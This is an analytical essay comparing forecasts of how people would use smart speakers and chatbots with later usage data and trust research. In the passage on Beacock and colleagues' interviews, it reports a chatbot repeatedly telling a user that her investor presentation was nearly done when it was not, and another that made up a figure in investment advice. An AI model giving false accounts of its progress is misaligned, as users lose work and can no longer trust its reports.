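OC&C Strategy Consultants' *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (February 2018) called voice "the next disruptive force in retail" and forecast that almost half of British homes would have a smart speaker by 2022. For the United States, OC&C forecast that by 2022 voice shopping would grow from about $2 billion to $40 billion and the share of homes with a smart speaker would rise from 13% to 55%. The American press release, which MarTech Series carried, argued that smart speakers were set to change retail, as e-commerce and mobile commerce had.

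The starting figure seems to rest on a survey. In Voicebot's *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S.* (2018), OC&C's estimate for 2017 is $1.8 billion, 36% of speaker owners use the device to shop, and each shopper spends $300 a year. The United States had about 126 million households, so:

126 million homes × 13% with a speaker × 36% who shop × $300 = $1.8 billion

Wider ownership alone would fall far short of the $40 billion forecast for 2022. If 55% of about 130 million homes have a speaker and 36% of those shop with it, each shopping home has to spend about $1,550 a year, five times as much as in 2017, to reach that total. Even if every home with a speaker shops with it, each has to spend about $560.

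There were also reasons to doubt the survey. Voicebot pointed out that the 36% was considerably higher than other researchers had reported. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Voice shopping through AI assistants will hit $40bn by 2022* (2018) reported that only 39% of consumers trusted the products a speaker picked for them, which is low for a way of shopping where customers can't see the products on offer.

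In August 2018 the news site The Information reported, from internal Amazon figures, that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those who had tried it did not do so again. Amazon replied that millions of customers used Alexa to shop. The leaked 2% and the survey's 36% aren't quite comparable, because the leaked figure covers part of one year and survey respondents may have counted adding milk to a shopping list as shopping, but the gap is very large. With 2% in place of 36%, the calculation above gives about $100 million for 2017, one-eighteenth of OC&C's estimate. The forecast therefore probably started from too high a figure for existing sales.

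Nobody has an exact figure for voice shopping in 2022. Juniper Research put purchases through voice assistants at $4.6 billion worldwide in 2021. Even if Americans had made all of them, OC&C's forecast for 2022 was still almost nine times that, an error of about +3.1 unless sales jumped that year. The ownership forecast was much closer. A 2022 survey by National Public Radio and Edison Research found that 35% of American adults owned a smart speaker. Adults and homes are different units, but treating them as equivalent gives an error of +0.7. If the ownership forecast had been the only mistake, voice shopping would still have reached about $25 billion. Most of the error came from how people used the speakers after buying them.

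People mostly used voice assistants to play music, ask about the weather and set timers. They could ask for these in one sentence, often with both hands busy, and judge the result at once by ear. Someone buying a jacket by voice has to listen to descriptions one at a time and can't see the jackets. Groceries, the most popular category in OC&C's survey, made up only 20% of voice purchases.

None of this earned Amazon much. Business Insider reported in November 2022 that the division that included Alexa had lost more than $3 billion in the first quarter and was on track to lose about $10 billion over the year. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon's devices business, which also makes Kindles and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. These losses came partly from a wrong forecast of how people would use the speakers, because their low price made sense only if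 owners went on to spend money through them.

### Alexa+

Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa with generative AI, as Alexa+. Amazon Prime members can use it free on Echo devices, tablets, the phone app and the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). The rebuild removes one explanation for the old pattern of use, that Alexa couldn't hold a conversation.

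Rijo (2026) reports in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that the volume of conversation with the new version has nearly doubled on Fire TV, Amazon's television system, and that viewers pick the assistant's top result 40% more often. But these viewers are getting help choosing something to watch, which is close to what people already used Alexa for.

When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan in October 2026, it published figures on how Japanese customers had been using Alexa. The Japanese news site Tanonews (2026) reports nearly 30 billion interactions over three years. In the last year, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion commands to lights, air conditioners and other household devices, and Echo speakers played 520 million hours of music. If interactions were spread evenly over the three years, household commands made up about a quarter of that year's total.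 Amazon's presenter also mentioned alarms, the weather and calls to grandparents, but she demonstrated the new assistant by asking it to recommend rainwear for a hike, add one of the results to her shopping cart and book a restaurant table for four.

Amazon once hoped people would shop through its speaker, but its hardware has moved closer to what people do with it. Amazon (2026) announced five new devices for the home, including a bedside clock, a photo frame and a smart display with a 16-inch screen.

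Shopping with an assistant has grown, though in another form. More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, in the 12 months to autumn 2026, and interactions rose by 570%, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). OC&C was partly right that people would ask an assistant for help with shopping. But the 400 million includes anyone who only asked about a refund or a late delivery, and a customer already in the store is much closer to buying than one standing in a kitchen. American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may lead people to buy more, or people with bigger orders may be more likely to want help.

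Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, now predicts that Alexa for Shopping will be the main AI agent people use to buy from Amazon. He told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside agents because the experience is still poor. Meta, which makes a rival agent called Muse, says that shopping is Muse's top use. Both statements can be true, since shopping could be the most common use of Muse and still account for a tiny share of Amazon purchases. Unlike OC&C, Amazon can help make its forecast come true, and it blocked Muse from its site about a month before Jassy spoke.

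### Replacing something familiar

In all these cases, forecasters began with something that people already paid for. They expected the telephone to replace telegrams, the phonograph to replace the stenographer, radio to replace the telegraph wire, and the speaker to take over part of the online store. AT&T similarly thought of the Picturephone as a better telephone. This is a sensible place to start, because an existing product has customers, prices and sales figures. OC&C could multiply figures for homes, shoppers and spending. No comparable figures existed for how much people would enjoy a long phone call with a friend in another town, because hardly anyone had been able to make one.

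Customers show what a device is useful for by trying things with it, at almost no extra cost once it is in the house. A subscriber who paid a flat rate for a telephone line to order goods could also call a sister at no extra charge, and someone who bought an Echo out of curiosity can ask it for a song. Fischer concludes that users often teach innovators what a technology is for.

If so, the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Radio resembled the telegraph in its engineering, but Sarnoff accurately forecast its use by comparing it to the phonograph, which people played in the living room in the evening. Similarly, the best comparison for the telephone at home was a visit from a friend, and for the Echo it was the kitchen radio. These comparisons are easier to see afterwards, and four well-known cases are too few to prove the point, but a forecaster can at least ask which existing habit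 the use of a new device will most resemble.

Forecasts have missed in both directions. The Institute for the Future's *From efficiency to sociability* describes a general shift from business tool to social medium, even for writing, which began as a way of keeping inventories. The telegraph shifted the other way, from private messages towards bulk news. So did the car, in Fischer's account, since manufacturers first marketed it largely for recreation and buyers then showed how useful it was for everyday transport. A forecaster who always predicted more recreational use would have been wrong about the car.

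People also retell these stories because the forecasts missed. They rarely retell the ones that came true, so these cases can't show how often forecasts of purpose go wrong. Some people in the industry also forecast correctly. Bell expected people to socialise by telephone, a few AT&T executives wanted to sell it for that, and Sarnoff foresaw the radio music box. The AT&T managers who overruled the "dreamers" had come from the telegraph business, and they expected customers to use the telephone as they had used the telegraph.

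## What people were expected to do with chatbots, and what they do

In 2016, technology companies expected people to use chatbots instead of apps and phone calls to deal with businesses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people inside and outside the industry expected it to take over web searches, programming, office paperwork and homework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since published analyses of millions of messages, so readers can check the later expectations in some detail.

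### "Bots are the new apps"

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told developers in March 2016 that "bots are the new apps". Two weeks later Facebook opened its Messenger service to bots run by businesses, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, joked that customers would never again have to call 1-800-Flowers to order from it. Both companies expected people to message businesses instead of installing an app for every shop or waiting on hold. That autumn the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with bots than with their spouse.

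Businesses had built about 100,000 Messenger bots after a year, by Facebook's count, but customers got little from them. The Information reported in February 2017 that Facebook's bots could handle only about 30% of requests without human help. Most bots of the time matched keywords or showed a menu of buttons, so they failed when a customer phrased a request in an unexpected way.

Apps and call centres both survived. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2016 and about the same number in 2024. Gartner's forecast about spouses is harder to check because, although it gives a threshold and a date, no survey counts both people's conversations with chatbots and those with their spouses.

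This miss was largely due to weak software, and the call-centre forecast looks better now that the software has improved. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats after one month. Its chief executive later said Klarna would hire people again so that customers could always reach a human.

The other half of the forecast has not come true, even with better software. Nadella and Zuckerberg imagined thousands of bots, each doing one job that a business had chosen for it. ChatGPT's users instead bring all kinds of requests to a single bot and decide for themselves what to use it for.

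### Four expectations about ChatGPT

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 because they feared that people would ask ChatGPT instead of searching, according to the New York Times. Two months later, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and said that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. In early 2024, Gartner forecast that traditional search volume would fall 25% by 2026.

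In *The End of Programming* (2023), the computer scientist Matt Welsh argued that writing programs by hand would die out because people would train AI systems to do the job. For office work, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2023 how many tasks in each occupation a language model could speed up. The 47% to 56% figure that one LEAP panelist used as a ceiling comes from their work. Such estimates, called exposure scores, describe what AI can do, but economists often use them to predict which workers it will affect.

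The expectation that students would cheat with chatbots came mostly from teachers and journalists, who are not technologists in the sense used here. The Atlantic published "The College Essay Is Dead" within a week of ChatGPT's release. New York City's public schools blocked the chatbot in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later.

### Sorting messages that nobody reads

Chatterji and colleagues had a language model classify ChatGPT messages, one chosen at random from each conversation in their sample. For each message, the model got a question and a list of permitted answers. It also saw up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. One question was whether the message seemed likely to be part of someone's job. The instructions gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?"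 as an example of something else. Another question was which of 24 categories the message belonged to, and the researchers grouped those categories into seven topics.

The researchers checked the model against people's judgments of conversations from WildChat, a public collection. But even a person reading the message would have to guess, for example, whether someone who wants a firmer letter to a landlord is a tenant or a lawyer.

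ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total in a year. The people who had signed up earliest changed almost as much as everyone else, so the growth did not come mainly from newcomers with different habits. Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring and ideas), seeking information, and writing together made up nearly 80% of messages, while programming made up only 4.2%. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied.

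OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October 2026 release, which classifies a million messages a month from adults.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
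| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| Everything else, including seeking information | 24.3% | 37.1% | +12.8 |

A forecaster with no theory about users, who measured the mix of purposes in July 2024 and assumed it would last, would have had a purpose-mix error of at least 22 points by September 2026.

The new figures can't be compared directly with the older ones because OpenAI enlarged its sample and revised the earlier months, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. In the revised series, the work share of messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% in September 2026. The remaining 67.8% is lower than the 73% non-work share that Chatterji and colleagues gave for June 2025, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that work use had risen.

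### Search, school and the office

People do use ChatGPT to look things up. Chatterji and colleagues found that seeking information grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Total traffic rose almost sixfold, so these messages increased from about 63 million a day to about 630 million. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Even if each of those 630 million messages had replaced a Google search, Google would have lost less than 5% of its searches, compared with the 25% that Gartner forecast for 2026. One message can replace several searches, so the true loss could be larger, but the gap from Gartner's forecast is wide. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that the revised data show a smaller rise, with information at about one message in five. Bing's share of searches worldwide rose only from about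 3% when Microsoft added the chatbot to about 4% two years later.

Cheating is much harder to check in logs. Chatterji and colleagues found that 10.2% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, but a student's request for an essay on Macbeth would probably be counted as writing. Their sample also leaves out everyone under 18, the group that New York's school officials were worried about. Anthropic (2026) reports that 21% of Claude conversations about coursework produced a document or report and 20% an explanation, but the classification doesn't show whether a teacher allowed either. Asking students directly may work better. In anonymous surveys of American high-school students by Stanford researchers, 60% to 70% admitted to some recent cheating, and that figure barely moved in the first months after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against a sudden wave of new cheaters, but it doesn't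 show how much students have since switched to AI from other methods.

The expectation about office work was right about volume, since work messages more than tripled in the year to June 2025, but less accurate about which workers would send them. In the St. Louis Fed paper that called adoption widespread but shallow, Bick and colleagues tested several sets of exposure scores, which explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the set. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores implied, perhaps because of rules on confidential data and standardized procedures. Chief executives, special education teachers and construction equipment operators used it more, perhaps because they have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs.

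Even a perfect ranking of tasks would have left most of the variation in AI use unexplained. The task accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the individual worker together accounted for 44%. Age, sex, race and education added very little, so the difference lies in things like experience, willingness to experiment and the workplace. Bick and colleagues also found that employees who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, out of an average of 4.7 tasks. Habits seem to spread from one task to the next, which a task-by-task forecast misses.

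Workers want advice as well as finished documents. According to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), decisions are the largest category of work use in the United States, at 21.6% of requests. The share of requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it. Its title suggests a shift away from seeking advice, but this finding, its main evidence, compares two settings and doesn't show a change over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that asking grew faster than doing in the year to mid-2025.

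### Where the programming went

The expectation that people would use AI to write code was badly wrong for ChatGPT. Programming was a small share of its messages in 2025, and by September 2026 programming, maths and data analysis together made up only 4.6%. Coding is a much larger share of Claude's use. Chatterji and colleagues cite a figure of 33% for programming's share of work-related Claude conversations, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding was still Claude's top use in February 2026, at 35%.

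Part of the gap comes from who uses each product, and part comes from a change in how programmers work. They increasingly use coding agents, which edit files and run programs for long stretches with few instructions. OpenAI leaves its own agent, Codex, out of the ChatGPT figures. OpenAI (2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its equivalent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that show signs of a coding agent more than doubled in the months after late 2025.

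Agents also make message counts a poor measure of use. In Claude's ordinary chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give the conversation 13 times as much weight for the same result. As people hand over longer tasks, the most fully delegated tasks will make up a smaller share of messages.

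What people use AI for also depends on the product. Software development makes up only 8.7% of Cowork use, according to The Decoder, and much of the rest is spreadsheets, slide decks and checklists. Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025 and found that health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and technology led on desktop computers during business hours. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A forecast of what people will use AI for can't be scored against a single answer, because use varies by product, device and day of the week.

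### Is companionship the leading use?

In April 2025, an article by Marc Zao-Sanders in Harvard Business Review ranked 100 uses of generative AI. Therapy and companionship came first, followed by organizing one's life and finding purpose. Five months later, Chatterji and colleagues reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were for games and role play. Tutoring was more than four times as common as these two categories combined.

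Zao-Sanders manually collected and labelled online articles and posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. Chatterji and colleagues argue that this probably gave an unrepresentative picture. People post when something surprised or moved them, and hardly anyone posts about using a chatbot to shorten an e-mail. The method can show that a use exists and matters to those who describe it, but it can't measure how common the use is.

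The logs have weaknesses too, and most would push the figure down. Each message gets only one label, so a question about sleeping badly after a divorce might count as health advice. People who want an artificial companion may use a service built for it, such as Character.AI, whose conversations are not in the sample. The companies also choose what to publish. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention erotic conversations, although there is plenty of other evidence that people have them.

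Correcting for these weaknesses could plausibly double or triple the 1.9%, but it is unlikely to make companionship the most common use of ChatGPT. The message data are the better guide to shares. Even 1.9% came to about 50 million messages a day at the traffic of June 2025.

Neither source can be used to check the LEAP panel's forecast that AI will provide daily companionship for 15% of adults by 2030. The forecast is about the share of adults, and 50 million messages could come from 25 million people sending two each or one million people sending 50 each.

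### A few people who want a great many stories

Gupta and colleagues show how much it can matter whether one counts messages or people. They studied 573,453 English-language conversations from the first WildChat release, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a language model to classify, from the opening of each conversation, whether the user was asking for fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. On 300 conversations that all three researchers also labelled by hand, 97% of those the model marked as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction.

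Requests for fiction made up 34% of the conversations. About half of these were for fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit. Hardly any forecasters had predicted this use. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some of them, whom Gupta and colleagues call "infinite story demanders", repeatedly requested versions of the same story, sometimes for months. Counting only one conversation per user reduced the share of fiction to 7.1%.

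Both figures are correct, but a company that pays for computing by the conversation needs the 34%, while someone who wants to know what a typical user does needs the 7.1%.

WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. People could use its chatbots without an account and found them on a site for machine-learning developers. The researchers estimate that the conversations came from about 10,000 people, an average of 57 each. On ChatGPT, writing made up about 24% of messages in mid-2025, and two-thirds of those reworked text that the user supplied. Writing from scratch, including e-mails, therefore made up only about 8%, so fiction must have been far below a third of messages.

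This also makes the ChatGPT figures less certain, because Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifier on WildChat, where a small group with unusual tastes wrote much of the material. The classifier may match human judgments more or less closely on ordinary ChatGPT messages, and nobody outside OpenAI can test which.

### One kind of work, measured twice

Logs and surveys should roughly agree on what people use AI for at work, since both measure it. Bick and colleagues tested this with a list of 332 work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which they did and which they used AI for. The researchers used the answers to calculate each activity's share of all AI use at work, then compared these shares with those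 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had derived from logs.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares matched in pattern exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The survey's correlation with the ChatGPT data was 0.11, with Copilot 0.10 and with Claude 0.34. The companies' logs did not agree well with each other either, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. The largest activity in each source shows how far apart they are:

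| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Chat logs and surveys disagree partly because of how they measure use. An activity's share of chats depends on how common the activity is, how many of the people who do it use AI, and how many chats it takes each time. If two activities are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes a single chat and the other takes ten, the second will appear ten times as large in the logs but the same size in the survey.

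Bick and colleagues think that most of the disagreement comes from how classifiers label chats. O*NET describes work partly by its purpose, so it counts an economics professor who analyses data for a paper as researching a topic in an area of expertise. A classifier that sees only a request to analyse data, and doesn't know the user's job, will pick a generic activity instead. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task, yet the classifier put 15.1% of ChatGPT's work messages there. The survey, by contrast, misses some editing, because lawyers and managers also edit but aren't asked about it unless it is among their ten listed tasks.

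The correlations of about 0.1 also make the conflict look a little worse than it is. In each comparison, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference. Ranking the activities by size, which gives extreme values less weight, raises the correlations with the survey to 0.40 for ChatGPT, 0.35 for Copilot and 0.57 for Claude. Grouping the 332 activities into nine broad ones raises the ordinary correlation to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but the correlation for Copilot is only 0.20.

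David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on both the ChatGPT paper and the survey, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people use ChatGPT in a way "so general that it applies to every job". In the ChatGPT data, the top use was documenting and recording information among educators, and making decisions and solving problems among sales staff. The later comparison is a reason to be cautious about this finding, because a classifier that ignores occupation would make different jobs look alike even if they weren't.

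Whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on the source used to check it. A forecast that editing would make up 15% of AI use at work would be almost exactly right according to ChatGPT's logs, but too high by a factor of about 150 according to the survey, an error of +7.2.

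## Whether people must trust a system before they rely on it

Message counts show what people bring to a chatbot, but not how far they act on its answers. Forecasts of reliance usually assume that people see that a machine is reliable, come to trust it, and then use it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, trace this view to research from the 1980s on much simpler machines. In that research, trust grows gradually while the machine performs well, and people withdraw it when the machine fails.

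The evidence only partly supports the idea that people must trust a system before they rely on it. If the idea were right, a forecaster could estimate future reliance from a survey of trust. People would rely little on a system with no track record, they would stop using it after seeing it make mistakes, and those who distrusted AI would use it less.

### Advice from an unknown algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people follow advice from an algorithm they know nothing about. Participants made a numerical estimate, saw some advice, and could then revise their estimate. Everyone doing the same task saw the same advice, which was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Some participants read that it came from other people, and some that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since the advice was a simple calculation from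 people's estimates.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 151, they have moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

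| Task | Participants | Weight on advice, "algorithm" | Weight on advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one person will like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave the algorithm's advice more weight even though its descriptions were very short, in one case just "An algorithm estimated". Logg and colleagues then showed the materials for the matchmaking task to 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for researchers on judgment and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that participants would put 0.14 more weight on advice from people than on the algorithm's, but participants put 0.12 less weight on it. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students.

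Some companies have made the same prediction as these academics, who weren't technologists in the sense used here. Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes that algorithms and human stylists choose together, put a personal note from a stylist in each box to draw attention to the stylist's part in the choice.

People's preference for the algorithm shrank when the alternative was their own estimate. In one experiment, 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in an airline traffic task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Seventy national security professionals, most of them working for the US government, gave little weight to advice from either the algorithm or other people. When given the algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

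Even lay people, who relied on the algorithm more than on a person, relied on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates, while the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same group. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's answer completely, but they gave it a weight of 0.34. They gave the single person's answer a weight of 0.24, when the ideal was about 0.5.

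The human advisers in these experiments were strangers with no special knowledge, which favored the algorithm. In earlier experiments cited by Logg and colleagues, people preferred a doctor's recommendation to a computer's, and their friends' suggestions for books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. The results show that people will take advice from an algorithm without a track record, but not that they prefer it to every human source.

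### After people see it make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) appears to show the opposite. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus. Before choosing, some saw how the model had done on 15 students, some saw how they had done themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither.

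In all four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often. The model forecast more accurately than people throughout. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger in predicting student success, and 90% to 97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and people's saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

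Seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it, from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale in the first study. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly change their confidence in themselves. Lower confidence in the model led to less use, which fits the common view, but confidence didn't fully explain the choices. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and in the human forecaster, yet most chose the human.

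The two sets of experiments agree better than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Later writers cited the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which it did not claim. People are willing to rely on an algorithm before they know how well it performs, but less willing after seeing it make mistakes, especially if the alternative is their own judgment.

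These experiments left out a common reason for using a chatbot, which is to avoid doing the work yourself. In the admissions task, participants had to make their own ten predictions whichever forecaster they chose, so choosing the model saved them no work and they had only accuracy to consider. People who use a chatbot to save work may keep using it after seeing it make mistakes, as anyone who uses one for long will.

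### How often people think they will use AI

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice in three studies with 2,691 people. The 24 tasks were all short, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or writing a thank-you message. In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot available on the same page. A separate sample read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

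People who were only asked whether they would use AI chose it for 33% of tasks, while people who did the tasks used it for 47%. On the log scale for uptake errors, that is an underestimate of 0.5 doublings. For the easier version of each task, the figures were 20% and 38%, an underestimate of 0.9 doublings. For five tasks, including the sum, an average of 2.3% said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people who did those tasks used it.

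Yu and colleagues measured predictions and behavior in different people because asking someone first could change what they do. A person who has just said they would add two numbers unaided may feel obliged to do so. But this between-subjects design can compare only averages. If the two samples were alike, the 14-point gap means that individuals would have been wrong about at least 14% of tasks. The share could be as high as 80% if everyone who expected to use AI worked alone and the 47% who used it had all expected not to.

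There are other reasons to be careful with the gap:

- The question was about what people would prefer, which isn't quite a prediction of what they will do.
- The chatbot was directly below the answer box, which makes it easier to use than one on another website.
- Paid online participants may care more about finishing quickly than people with a personal stake in the answer.
- A single prompt counted as using AI, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer.

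The last three probably raised measured use above what it would be for the same people at home. The direction of the error is still informative, because a forecaster would leave out the people who said they would do without AI.

The second study examined how much time AI would save. One group predicted how long tasks would take, and another did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot they had to use.

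| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately estimated how long they would take without AI, but they expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from chance, and on the easy tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, even though participants copied 41% of their prompts from the instructions. Software developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them.

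A little experience with AI did not correct this, as it should have if people adjusted their use to a tool's performance. In the third study, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, two tasks without it, or none. They then did two easy tasks with AI as an option. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this only minutes later and acknowledge that it may be inertia. The studies didn't measure trust, so they can't show that it is irrelevant, but they suggest that on small tasks, people's decisions about using AI depend heavily on what seems quick and on what they have just been doing.

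### "I never had it in the first place"

Beacock and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or the research firm Gemic, interviewed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. All the main participants used a chatbot every day. They kept video diaries, and the researchers then visited them at home or work for interviews of about two hours.

Many users had seen chatbots make serious errors and kept using them. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, she had to make the presentation herself. She said she never considered giving up the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. An American medical student asked for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that the chatbot had made up a key figure. "Trust can't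 be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

Beacock and colleagues conclude that people weighed the chance of an error against a feeling that AI made them more capable, which the researchers call perceived agency. A salesman described this as a calculation in which the risk was worth taking if an error was unlikely and would have minor consequences. Participants judged the chatbot more by what it did for them than by how reliable it was.

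Someone who acts on an answer could be said to trust it at that moment. That is true if trust means a willingness to take the risk, but then everyone who relies on a system trusts it by definition, and a survey of trust can't add anything to a record of use. The common view is useful for forecasting only if trust means something a researcher can measure separately, such as a belief that the answers are accurate. By that definition, the medical student relied on a system he didn't trust.

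The sample is a bigger problem. The study included only daily users, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad error. It shows that some people keep using a chatbot they consider unreliable, but it can't show how many stop. Dietvorst and colleagues may have described the people who stop.

Doubts matter more when a person has to answer to others for a mistake. Rebecca Yu, Valerie Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Many worried about invented facts and about systems that can't explain their output. One legal specialist said it had become slightly shameful to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who thinks a client will reoffend, but can't cross-examine a risk score. Whether people used AI depended partly on how trustworthy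 it seemed, but also on professional experience, their own liability and the effects on patients, clients or the public.

These interviews also suggest that trust can follow use. People in all four fields said that colleagues' opinions of AI tools had improved with exposure. At one hospital, clinicians who had been unenthusiastic began trying a language model after the hospital provided a secure version.

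### Half of adults use it, and a sixth expect it to do good

Surveys show a similar gap between use and approval in the whole population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% used chatbots, while 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. People were a little more hopeful about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

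The published tables don't give these attitudes separately for users and non-users. But even if every optimist used a chatbot, 33% of adults, or two-thirds of all users, would be using one without expecting AI to be good for society. It's still possible that no user is a pessimist, because the 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who are pessimists add up to less than 100% and might not overlap.

Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected a negative effect on society. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the group did both, and some overlap remains even if each figure is too high by its margin of error of about four points. This age group was both the most likely to use chatbots and the most pessimistic. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect.

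Optimism and use go together in some comparisons. Americans with higher incomes were more likely than those with lower incomes to use chatbots (66% against 41%) and to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (23% against 14%). But optimism is a poor guide to growth in use. The Next Web, a technology news site, cites an earlier Pew survey from 2024 in which 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Two years later, 16% expected a positive effect on society, while the share using chatbots had risen from 33% to 49%. The wording of both questions changed somewhat, but not enough to suggest that growing approval drove the growth in use.

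### What a survey of trust can tell a forecaster

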